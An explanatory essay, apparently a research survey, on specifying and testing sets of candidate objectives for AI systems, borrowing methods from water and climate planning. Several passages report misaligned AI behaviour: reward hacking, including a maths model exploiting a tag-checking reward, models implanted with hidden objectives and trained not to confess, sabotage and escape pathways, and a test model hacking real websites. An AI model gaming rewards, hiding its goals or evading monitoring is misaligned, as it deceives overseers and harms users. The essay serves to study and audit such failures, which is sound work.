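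Ensembles are attractive mainly because designers can measure disagreement with little effort. To find the shared error, designers need information from outside the ensemble, such as the correct answers to the mathematics problems. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) shows that in some problems a system can learn the limits of its uncertainty set from experience, but the learner in that paper already knows its reward function and is uncertain only about outcomes.

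### Discounting uncertain rewards

Designers can give less weight to rewards that seem unreliable, instead of taking the lowest score. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) discounts a reward more heavily during training when either of two kinds of disagreement is high. The first is among several neural networks that estimate the long-term value of each action, and it tends to be high where the system has little experience. The second is among the people who rate the system's behaviour.

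The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent on simple grid worlds. It also kept safety violations near zero when Singha added 10 to 30 percent noise to the ratings, while violations under other methods rose steadily with the noise. But the ratings came from three simulated annotators, so the experiments do not show how real people's disagreements relate to errors in a reward.

That relationship determines the size of the set. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between proxy and true reward for a given situation and action, $\sigma_m$ the disagreement among the networks, and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement among the annotators. The method assumes that

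$$\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta| \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h)$$

for some function $f$ that increases with both kinds of disagreement. Singha proves that training with the discount settles on a single solution, but the proof does not establish this inequality, and $f$ is an assumption rather than something fitted to human data.

The inequality is doubtful because the method treats each rating as the proxy reward plus noise, so the spread of the ratings reflects the noise and not the distance between the proxy and what people want. If all the annotators like flattery, they will agree on a high score for a flattering answer. The networks will also agree once they have seen enough such answers, and training will hardly discount the reward.

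## What carries over from planning to AI objectives and what does not

Annotators who all like flattery can mislead designers in the same way that similar climate models can mislead a water utility. Parallels like this suggest that designers of AI objectives could borrow from planners. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Planners and designers both make conditional guarantees, which hold only if the truth lies in a stated set.
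2. Neither group has agreed probabilities for the members of its set.
3. Planners have long practice in exposing their sets to challenge.

The first premise is true of the correlated-proxy bound, for example. The second is only partly true. Assistance games need probabilities, so planning methods fit worst-case training better. The Colorado decision supports the third, since outside specialists disputed the assumption about upstream demand and the Bureau's own simulations showed how much that assumption mattered.

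The argument also needs a fourth premise, that methods developed for sets of futures still work on sets of objectives. Most objections to borrowing these methods are objections to this premise.

### Optimisation pressure

Leaving a drought out of the planners' set does not make it more likely. Training, however, pushes a policy towards whatever behaviour earns more reward, so it can push the policy into a gap in a set of objectives, as happened with the car that parked on the slip road.

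Planners have met a version of this problem because they also use computers to search for good plans. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) looked for rules to operate the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which generate power, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi from floods. Full reservoirs generate more power but have less room for floodwater. The researchers expressed these aims mathematically in four ways, or framings, and ran a search algorithm on each.

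One framing used maximin because the agriculture ministry wanted cautious rules, especially for floods. Each day received a flood penalty that rose steeply once the river at Hanoi passed 11.25 metres. The framing averaged this penalty over 20 years and scored each set of rules by its worst average in 50 simulations. Several of the resulting rules kept the reservoirs high and did well on hydropower, but failed to protect Hanoi from a flood with a 1 in 100 chance in any year. Dry years had lowered the 20-year averages enough to hide severe floods, and many small floods could produce the same average as a few disastrous ones.

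A less extreme framing gave better protection. It required the river to stay below the top of the dikes, at 13.4 metres, in 99 percent of 1,000 simulated single years.

Quinn and colleagues found the failures by retesting all the rules on 100 times as many simulated flows and scoring them on the other framings' objectives. The retest showed that the maximin flood score was unstable, and nearly all the rules scored worse on the larger sample, whichever framing had produced them. It also showed a separate fault in the rules from framings based mostly on averages, which fitted the original flows too closely and gave less flood protection on new ones.

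*Solving the robustness puzzle* (Sangiorgio and Castelletti, 2025) also found that the optimisation method can strongly affect robustness when the scenarios cover a wide range of futures, though the effect depends on how planners measure robustness.

Designers can copy both Red River tests by trying a trained policy in situations it did not meet in training and scoring it under candidate objectives left out of training. But they will have to repeat the tests more often than planners do. Operators' rules do not change the flows into the reservoirs, so one large sample can test every set of rules. A new AI policy gets into new situations, which a sample collected under the old policy may not include. Designers also need another test if they respond to a bad result by training on the test.

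### Records and judgements

The Red River team used 51 years of measured flows to generate artificial ones. Anyone who doubts the artificial flows can compare them with the record, and future measurements will show whether the river has changed. Designers of AI objectives have no such record. They must make assumptions about how ratings, choices and instructions relate to what people want. If those assumptions are wrong, people may still approve of the results, as they would of flattery.

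Planners also depend on judgements when they decide what counts as a good result. On the Red River, the national flood control committee suggested the flood penalty, stakeholders supplied its alarm levels, and the agriculture ministry had approved the measure of water shortage. The formula still produced rules that favoured hydropower over Hanoi's safety. Quinn and colleagues conclude that consulting people about their aims does not guarantee good policies, because nobody can tell in advance which formula best expresses those people's attitude to risk.

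This lesson applies directly to AI. People who approve a reward function have not necessarily approved the behaviour it leads to, so designers should show them the behaviour as well. Designers have an advantage over planners because they can collect a thousand new judgements in a week, while a planner has to wait a year for another year of flow data. But more judgements of the same kind reduce only random errors.

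### Objectives without a common unit

Planners can compare a plan's results across futures because an acre-foot is the same amount of water in a wet future as in a dry one. Reward functions have no common unit, so doubling every number in one of them can change which policy maximin selects over a set of reward functions, even though it doesn't change how that function ranks policies.

Suppose designers are unsure whether people using an assistant care more about speed or accuracy, and are choosing between a careful policy and a fast one. The table gives each policy's score under both candidate objectives, with the reference policy at zero. In the last two rows, the designers have halved the accuracy scores.

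| Policy | Speed objective | Accuracy objective | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 8 | 2 | **4** |
| Fast | 6 | 3 | **3** | 5 |
| Careful, accuracy halved | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fast, accuracy halved | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **2.5** |

Bold marks the choice under each criterion. Rescaling the accuracy scores switches the maximin choice from the fast policy to the careful one, and the minimax regret choice from the careful policy to the fast one, even though the policies and the people stay the same. If the designers multiply the accuracy scores by $k$, the maximin choice changes where $3k = 2$, at $k = 2/3$, and the minimax regret choice changes where $5k = 4$, at $k = 0.8$.

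*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that scaling or shifting a whole set of rewards together leaves the worst-case solution unchanged, so only the rewards' relative scale matters. It adds that a policy that is robust over one version of the set is not necessarily robust over all the rescaled versions at once.

Designers therefore need a rule for putting objectives on the same scale, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices. Liu and colleagues scale every reward function to a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If the standard deviations in the example were 1 for speed and 2 for accuracy, this would halve the accuracy scores, and maximin would select the careful policy. *MORAL* (2022) divides each reward function by what its own expert policy earns. If the fast and careful policies were the experts, this would divide the speed scores by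 6 and the accuracy scores by 8. The worst score would then be 0.33 for the careful policy and 0.375 for the fast one, so maximin would select the fast policy.

Both rules also remove information about how much is at stake, so an objective that concerns people's lives ends up on the same scale as one that concerns their convenience. *MORAL* partly avoids this by learning the weight of each objective from people's preferences instead of using maximin. It normalises the rewards so that one answer can't rule out too many of the possible weights.

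Another approach is to measure the share of attainable reward that a policy loses, which has no units. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states and two candidate objectives, each rewarding a different state. A policy that alternates between the states loses half the attainable reward under either objective, and no policy has a better worst case. Removing the units does not help if the set is too wide. The thesis proves that no policy can do well in the worst case if the set contains enough reward functions, such as a function and its opposite.

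Planners have the same difficulty when they compare different kinds of results, such as floods and electricity. Quinn and colleagues kept these results separate instead of converting them into money, because a single combined score might let one aim dominate unexpectedly. They recommend adding economic estimates later, when officials choose among the rules the search has found.

Satisficing transfers best of the planners' criteria. If designers require a policy to beat the reference policy under every candidate objective, both policies in the example pass. Rescaling the objectives doesn't change this, because multiplying by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss. For the same reason, a positive correlated-proxy bound rules out reward hacking whatever units the designers use. Designers still have to justify the threshold, which Phoenix said the Bureau had failed to do on the Colorado.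 A policy that beats a poor reference policy may also still be poor.

### When people disagree about values

Planners have studied value disagreement as "normative uncertainty". *Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties* (Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch, 2020) defines this as a situation in which several incompatible options are each partly morally defensible, or no option is fully defensible.

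Some researchers include values as well as facts in the uncertainty set. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) combines several climate models with several discount rates. The economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern disagreed about climate policy largely because they chose different numbers for one ethical component of the discount rate. According to the paper, a planner can be uncertain about this component for two reasons. The planner may want to follow the public's preferences without knowing what they are, which is a question of fact, or people may disagree so sharply that learning more about their preferences will not resolve the uncertainty.

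The meaning of an AI guarantee depends on what the uncertainty set contains. If the set contains guesses about what one person wants, the guarantee holds as long as one of the guesses is right. If it contains the objectives of different people, no single objective is the true one. The policy has to be acceptable under all of them, and the guarantee doesn't cover anyone whose objective is not in the set.

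Researchers at Delft University of Technology have built JUSTICE, a climate and economic model that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each region chooses how far to cut its emissions, and the model calculates the cost of the cuts, the resulting climate and the damage. The model produces a set of policies, rather than a single best one, in which improving one result means worsening another.

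*Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models* (Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel, 2026) uses JUSTICE to compare ethical views. A utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, while a prioritarian gives more weight to people who are worse off. The prioritarian view led to deeper emission cuts in every socioeconomic scenario and assigned more of them to developed regions.

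Normative uncertainty explained more than half the variance in emission cuts in 2050. Uncertainty about society and the economy came next, and it mattered more towards the end of the century. Uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions mattered least. The ranking probably depends on which ethical views and scenarios the researchers included, since a narrower range of views would explain less of the variance. Still, the ranking suggests that better climate forecasts would not settle the argument about how much to cut emissions over the next few decades.

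Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026) argue in *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty* that separating uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values shows people whether more scientific evidence or more discussion of ethics would help end a deadlock. Duffey's proposal samples possible futures and human values together, so a single failure rate would not show whether a policy failed because of an unlucky future or because some people object to what it does. AI designers could apply the same separation by reporting the two causes of failure separately.

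Planners have not resolved the underlying disagreements. When people disagree even about what the problem is, *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* recommends working through several framings and learning from each. *How to build a campfire* (2026) argues that inviting more people to help build the model is not enough, because participants' own interests and strategies influence their views of justice. It proposes that participants use the model to discuss what each outcome would imply for a particular question of justice. That could help a group of AI users understand why they disagree, but they would still need a way to decide.

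### Objectives that an AI may have acquired

Designers could include the right human objective in their set and still train a system that pursues something else, because training rewards behaviour and does not install an objective directly. They also have to consider a second set, the objectives the AI may have acquired. Planning has no close counterpart to this problem. A dam operator might ignore the agreed rules, but other people can detect this by measuring how much water the dam releases.

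*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies how much to rely on an AI that may be fully aligned with its designer or trying to do as much harm as possible. Its example is a medical treatment worth +1 to each patient it helps and −1 to each patient it harms. The treatment helps 4/9 of the patients in one group. The designer decides how many patients to treat and what information the AI receives, and the AI chooses the patients.

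If the AI receives unrestricted information and treats 4/9 of the group, it could choose exactly the patients who benefit, for a result of +4/9, or only patients who don't, for −4/9. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unrestricted information, each unit of improvement in the best case makes the worst case one unit worse. Limiting how many patients the AI treats reduces the best-case gain and the worst-case loss by the same amount.

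Restricting the information the AI receives gives a better trade-off. Suppose the AI can still identify patients who are certain to benefit, but nothing it receives lets it identify patients with less than a 1/3 chance of benefiting. The table compares the options for a designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

| Information for the AI | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
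|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unrestricted | 4/9 | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| restricted | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/18 | **1/36** |

With restricted information, the best case improves by three units for each unit the worst case loses. Fudenberg and Liang also show that the designer should rely on the AI first in groups where the treatment helps about half the patients. In their example with three age groups, a designer who becomes more cautious first stops using the AI for the over-75s, because the treatment helps only a tenth of them.

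The worst case in this model is an AI that does all the harm the rules allow. No other objective could lead to a worse result, so the designer gets a guarantee without listing the objectives the AI might have. The guarantee does depend on what the AI can infer. If a capable system could identify patients with less than a 1/3 chance of benefiting, the worst case would be worse than the designer calculated. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems for future work. Including them might change how much a designer wants to rely on the AI, but would not make the worst case any worse.

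Auditors instead try to find out what objective a system has. To test auditing methods, researchers give a model a hidden objective and see whether auditors can identify it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues (described in *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams identified a hidden objective related to reward hacking. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an AI agent solved the same exercise 13 percent of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, and combining the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42 percent.

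Sheshadri and colleagues extended the test to 56 models with 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

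The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the models, and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. Results varied widely with the training method. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent for the hardest.

The investigator's findings also depended on where it looked. One tool supplied summaries of test conversations that mostly concerned opportunities for sabotage. The investigator detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the tool, up from 17 without it, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the models roughly one-third as often as before, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Planners can miss failures in much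 the same way when they sample too narrow a range of futures.

Like the Bureau's percentages for Lake Powell, these success rates are shares of a set that researchers chose. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training on one behaviour leaves traces that more gradual training might not. The scoring was also generous, since auditors of a real model would have no answer key for checking which of ten guesses was right.

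Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective of the hardest type in this test. If an audit that detects such objectives 22 percent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. For an objective unlike any that researchers have implanted, nobody knows the detection rate, so the developer cannot do this calculation.

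## How to justify, test and report a candidate-objective set

Readers of an audit or a worst-case guarantee need to know where its list of objectives came from and what happens under objectives that aren't on it. Planners already publish much of this information about the futures they consider, and AI designers could adapt these practices.

| Step | Use on AI systems so far |
|---|---|
| Explain the source of the candidates and every exclusion | partial, since some methods generate candidates by a stated rule |
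| Fill gaps with the most dissimilar candidates | no known use, though suitable distance measures exist |
| Enlarge the set until the claim fails | partial, in small reinforcement learning tests |
| Repeat the test with sets that other people build | partial, with outsiders testing against their own objective |
| Score the policy under objectives held back from the design | partial, and sometimes by accident |
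| Run scenario discovery over objectives | by analogy only, though researchers search environments this way |
| Publish a short model statement | by analogy only, though safety cases contain parts of one |

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to tidy its shared files. The reference policy is the script it uses now. Measured in standard deviations under the script, the assistant does better by 3 on finishing the work, 2 on speed and 4 on saving storage. It does worse by 2 on side effects, such as moving files that someone still needs. A candidate objective consists of four weights that add up to 1, and the assistant passes under a candidate if its weighted gain is above zero:

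$$3w_{\text{work}} + 2w_{\text{speed}} + 4w_{\text{storage}} - 2w_{\text{side}} > 0.$$

### Where the candidates come from

The company surveys 90 staff about what they want from the assistant and converts each answer into weights. It designs with 60 of the answers and holds back the other 30. None of the 60 gives side effects more than 35 percent of the weight, so the company caps that weight at 40 percent in its set. A critic can check this reason, but couldn't check a bare statement that higher weights are implausible. The critic could also dispute it, for instance by pointing out that the survey missed the legal department.

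Designers who learn candidates from human feedback must also disclose what they assume about the people giving it. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns reward functions from several kinds of feedback at once, includes tests with deliberately wrong assumptions. In one test, the method assumes that the people labelling behaviour are nearly rational when their labels are very noisy. Designers could run the same test and add the resulting reward functions to the set.

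The Bureau of Reclamation filled gaps in its set of flow sequences by adding the sequences least like those it already had. To do the same with objectives, designers need a measure of distance between reward functions that ignores their units. *MAVRL* uses one called EPIC distance. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a score called TAC, which compares how two reward functions rank a collection of recorded behaviours. Ten recordings, for example, make 45 pairs. If one new candidate orders 3 of those pairs differently from its closest match in the set, and another orders 20 differently, designers would add the second.

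This can miss the disagreements that matter. If the assistant never deletes a contract in any recording, a candidate that forbids deleting contracts looks the same as one that allows it. The paper recommends TAC for a large, diverse collection of behaviours, which designers may not have. Designers who filter out dubious candidates, as the Bureau did with wet sequences, should publish the filter and the results they get without it.

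Designers could decide how many candidates are enough by copying a test from Bonham (2023), *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*. Bonham ranked Lake Mead policies over 500 futures, ranked them again over smaller samples, and counted a sample as accurate if its ranking had a correlation of at least 0.975 with the full ranking. If policies rank about the same over 100 candidates as over 200, more candidates from the same source will probably add little, though candidates from a different source might add more.

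### Finding the breaking point

The company claims that the assistant beats the script under every candidate that gives side effects up to 40 percent of the weight. To find the breaking point, it raises that limit until the claim fails. If it divides the weight only between finishing the work and side effects, the assistant's gain over the script is $3(1-w)-2w$, where $w$ is the weight on side effects, and the gain reaches zero at $w = 0.6$. But some candidates put all the remaining weight on speed, where the assistant gains only 2, and for those the gain reaches zero at $w = 0.5$. The breaking point of the whole set is therefore 0.5, which the company would have overstated if it had tested only the first split.

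A reader who thinks the survey's limit is too low can now accept the claim up to 50 percent without trusting the survey. That figure depends on the units, so the company also has to publish its scaling rule. If it had measured side effects in units half as large, the loss would be 4 and the breaking point one third.

The correlated-proxy bound has a similar breaking point. In the example where the reference policy shows a behaviour a third of the time, designers who measured a correlation of 0.8 could report that their claim holds for correlations down to about 0.71. Liu and colleagues did part of this when they calculated worst cases for correlations other than the one they had assumed in training.

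A claim that a reward function works can also fail when training runs longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty proxies and then used them to train new policies from scratch. The new policies performed close to the best possible in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tests. In the glucose test, though, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than during the repair. A claim about a reward function should therefore state how much training it was tested with.

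### Sets that other people build

The company's staff union might build its own set, with different candidates. McPhail and colleagues' guidance for planners gives a way to compare the results. If $R_i^a$ and $R_i^b$ are the scores of policy $i$ under two sets, the average relative difference over $n$ policies is

$$\Delta = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|R_i^a-R_i^b|}{\tfrac12\big(|R_i^a|+|R_i^b|\big)}.$$

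Suppose three versions of the assistant pass under 80, 70 and 50 percent of the company's candidates, and under 60, 65 and 40 percent of the union's. Then $\Delta$ is about 19 percent. More importantly, the leading version changes from the first to the second. McPhail and colleagues advise planners in this position to use their judgement, or to conclude that they cannot identify the most robust option. The company could report the disagreement and let its managers decide whose candidates fit the job.

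Outsiders can run such tests without seeing how a developer trained its system. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes an organisation that buys a policy and can only send it situations and receive actions. The vendor may have trained the policy on a reward that leaves out something the buyer needs, so the buyer applies its own measures of performance and safety and repeats the evaluation at different noise levels. This tests the policy against one outside objective in many environments, and a buyer could extend it by scoring the same actions under many objectives.

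### Objectives held back from the design

The company can use the 30 survey answers it locked away to test whether it fitted the assistant too closely to the other 60. *R²PO* (2026) reports a small case in which the final evaluation provided this kind of test by accident. A language model was learning to solve mathematics problems. Its training reward checked only that the tags marking its reasoning and answer were present, while the evaluation allowed each tag only once. Late in training, the model began to write redundant blocks of reasoning, which the training reward did not penalize but which failed the evaluation.

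Developers already hold back data when they train reward models, to check whether the reward model predicts people's choices between existing answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that passing this test doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because training then moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the data. A test of held-back objectives therefore has to score what the finished policy does instead.

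If all 30 held-back objectives pass, the company can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the assistant fails under a fraction $p$ of objectives from this source. The chance that 30 random ones all pass is $(1-p)^{30}$, which drops to 5 percent at $p \approx 0.095$. The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 9.5 percent. Duffey recommends a similar kind of interval, the Clopper-Pearson interval, for estimates from small samples.

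| Held-back objectives, all passing | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure among the 30 would raise the limit from 9.5 to about 15 percent.

The limit covers only objectives from the same source, here staff who would answer such a survey, and not those of customers whose records are in the files. It also assumes that the objectives are independent. If the 30 answers came from three departments, and everyone in a department wanted the same thing, the company would in effect have run three tests, and the limit would be 63 percent.

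### Scenario discovery over objectives

The company also wants to know what happens beyond the breaking point, so it builds a wider set of 200 candidates in which side effects can have any weight. The assistant fails under 40 of them, for a pass rate of 80 percent. That rate doesn't show who would be unhappy with the assistant.

A PRIM search finds the box "weight on side effects above 0.6", which contains 36 of the candidates. The assistant fails under 32 of these, so the box's density (the share of its candidates that are failures) is 89 percent. There are 40 failures in total, so its coverage (the share of all failures that it contains) is 80 percent. Outside the box, the assistant fails under 8 of 164 candidates, or about 5 percent.

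Two readers can now draw different conclusions from the same test. One thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the true weight is above 0.6, and the other thinks the chance is 5 percent. If each treats the candidates inside the box as equally likely, and those outside it likewise, their estimates of the chance of failure are

$$0.5 \times 0.89 + 0.5 \times 0.05 \approx 47\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05 \times 0.89 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 9\%.$$

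Neither would have learned this from the pass rate. In this example they could do better by calculating that the assistant always passes when the weight is below one half and always fails when it is above two thirds. Real objectives are rarely simple weighted sums, so designers would need the search.

The company can also use the box to find a repair. Suppose the assistant asks before moving a file, which cuts its advantage on speed from 2 to 1.5 and its loss on side effects from 2 to 0.5. The breaking point then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Before relying on the box, the company should test it on new candidates, because the algorithm set the limit of 0.6 to fit the first 200.

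This step may take less work for AI designers than for planners, who have to simulate a plan again for every new future. The assistant behaves the same way whichever candidate is right, so the company can record its behaviour once and score the recordings under all 200 candidates. This advantage disappears if people have to judge each recording under each objective. In that case, designers could train a statistical model to label most of the cases, as Arzamasov and Böhm did.

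The nearest precedent in AI is a search over environments rather than objectives. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) generates situations for a machine-learning system by combining actors, surroundings and behaviours according to a grammar, then looks for those in which the system violates a requirement. It warns that the failures found depend on the grammar and the space explored. A list of objectives has the same weakness, since no search over the company's four aims would reveal that people also care about confidentiality.

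### A short model statement

The company could put its results on one page.

| Item | The company's statement |
|---|---|
| Set | All mixtures of four aims (finishing work, speed, storage, side effects) with up to 40% of the weight on side effects. Source: a survey of staff. Units: standard deviations under the current script. |
| Criterion and threshold | The assistant must beat the script under every candidate. |
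| Breaking point | 50% of the weight on side effects |
| Wider test | Fails under 40 of 200 candidates, of which 32 give side effects more than 60% of the weight |
| Held-back test | 30 of 30 pass, so the failure rate among similar staff is at most about 9.5%. |
| Known gaps | Confidentiality; the legal department; customers. Staff stated weights but did not review the assistant's behaviour. |
| Triggers for revision | Any retraining; access to a new kind of file; a complaint that no candidate explains |

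The last two rows matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on the claim next year. A trigger is useful only if someone monitors it and can withdraw the assistant in time, as with planners' signposts.

### What safety cases and system cards disclose

In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows the usual form. It starts with one claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and addresses "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. A breaking point would fit among the defeaters. The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques".

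Not every safety case needs a set of objectives. Developers can argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, that their controls would stop it, or that it is aligned and would not try. Only the argument from alignment depends directly on the model's objectives. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) agrees with Balesni and colleagues' cautious approach, which is to assume that the AI is misaligned and make no argument from alignment. Developers who do this don't have to choose a set of objectives, but they do have to show that their controls work against a model trying to defeat them.

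The same paper notes that safety engineers normally list the hazards first and then argue that they have dealt with each one. An argument it examined about a model's inability to scheme did not start with such a list, although the complete safety case made up for this by covering separate risk pathways. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from established practice, among other things by rarely using safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The triggers in the company's statement are meant to help manage hazards in this way.

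Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several risk reports that address the objectives a model may have acquired. The first was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), which covered nine pathways to sabotage, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 both include a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again said it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" of the relevant kind, but it had observed the model's willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

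These statements rule out a region of possible objectives without listing the ones that remain. Outsiders can dispute the evidence for the exclusion, but unlike the union in the company's case, they have no candidates to rescore.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more explicit about its structure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its definition of misalignment in *Anthropic Risk Report*, which counts a computation inside the model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a fully informed reasonable person would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

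| Part of a model statement | Nearest counterpart in the August report |
|---|---|
| Human objectives | one standard, based on a reasonable person and the constitution |
| Set of dangers | eight pathways, such as undermining safety research or escaping to outside computers |
| Defence of the set | a claim that "threat modeling is sufficient" |
| Breaking point | a warning that many claims fail if models can hide misbehaviour well |
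| Known gaps | four limitations, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes |
| Revision | a new report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) |

The first row is the furthest from planning practice. Reasonable people disagree about what is objectionable, and we can't tell from a single standard whether a conclusion depends on who is judging. Mowshowitz raises the related problem that a model might have good reasons to break one of these norms, and that in some situations every option breaks one.

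Developers also publish broader reports on new models, called system cards. In a 2026 card covering Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rates alignment risk as low but adds that the general release of Claude Fable 5 created new pathways to harm. It would be sensible for any model statement to list wider release as a reason to review the candidate set, because new users may have objectives the designers haven't considered.

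### False assurance and training to the test

A long document can make a weak argument look thorough. Part of the case in the 186-page August report is that Anthropic's monitoring would probably detect serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz answers that in 141,006 test runs a model had unintended access to the internet, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at another company prompted a large review. Mowshowitz still thinks the report was worth publishing, because it disclosed alarming facts that Anthropic could have withheld.

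A one-page statement would make the weak points easier to find, but readers may remember "at most 9.5 percent" and forget that the figure covers only staff who answer surveys. Printing the known gaps beside the number helps only if readers look at both.

Publishing the set creates a different problem, because developers can train against it, on purpose or not. Mowshowitz argues that answering each danger on a list of eight counts for much only if the list is a "held out test set", meaning the developer did not prepare for those particular dangers. A section of Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 addresses part of this worry and finds little risk from contamination or Goodhart's law. Mowshowitz is less confident about the August report, since developers who know what they will measure are likely to optimize for it.

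Keeping the held-back objectives secret does not by itself prevent misleading results if developers can keep retrying. An assistant that fails on 10 percent of objectives has a 4 percent chance of passing all 30 held-back ones by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes all 30 is 58 percent. The company could then publish that version's perfect score and falsely claim that it fails on at most 9.5 percent of objectives. It should use each held-back set once, or report how many versions it tried.

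Developers also choose their own tests and the terms on which outsiders check them. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto their review, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also saw extensive non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. They agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviews cover different risks, so greater access may not explain the disagreement, but it let METR check a judgement about a threshold that other readers had to take largely on trust.

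### Common reference sets

Ofwat gave every water company the same scenarios to keep companies from relying only on tests they chose themselves. A regulator or standards body could publish a reference set of objectives for AI assistants that handle personal files, for example. Buyers could then compare products, and a developer could not improve its pass rate by leaving out the objectives of people its product serves badly. Auditors can already compare their methods in a similar way, by testing them on the same hidden behaviours in the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built.

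A common set would be harder to defend for objectives than for droughts. Whoever compiled it would have to decide whose values to include and how to scale them against one another, and both decisions can change which policy ranks first. The set would also have to vary by use, because a reasonable weight on side effects for a file assistant may be far too low for a system that runs a power station. Every developer would train against the same set, so an omission could affect all their products.

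The best remedy for training to the test is probably to publish part of the set and give the rest to an outside body, which would use each sealed objective once and then release it. If both parts come from the same source, a policy that passes under all 200 public objectives but only 24 of 30 sealed ones has almost certainly adapted to the public list. Developers could add objectives for their own products, as Ofwat lets water companies add their own scenarios.

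This arrangement depends on an outside body that developers can't influence and that has enough access to run the tests. A sealed objective from the same source as the public ones will have the same omissions, so the body would need to keep collecting objectives from people who had no part in the first set, starting with those who complain about the systems already in use.
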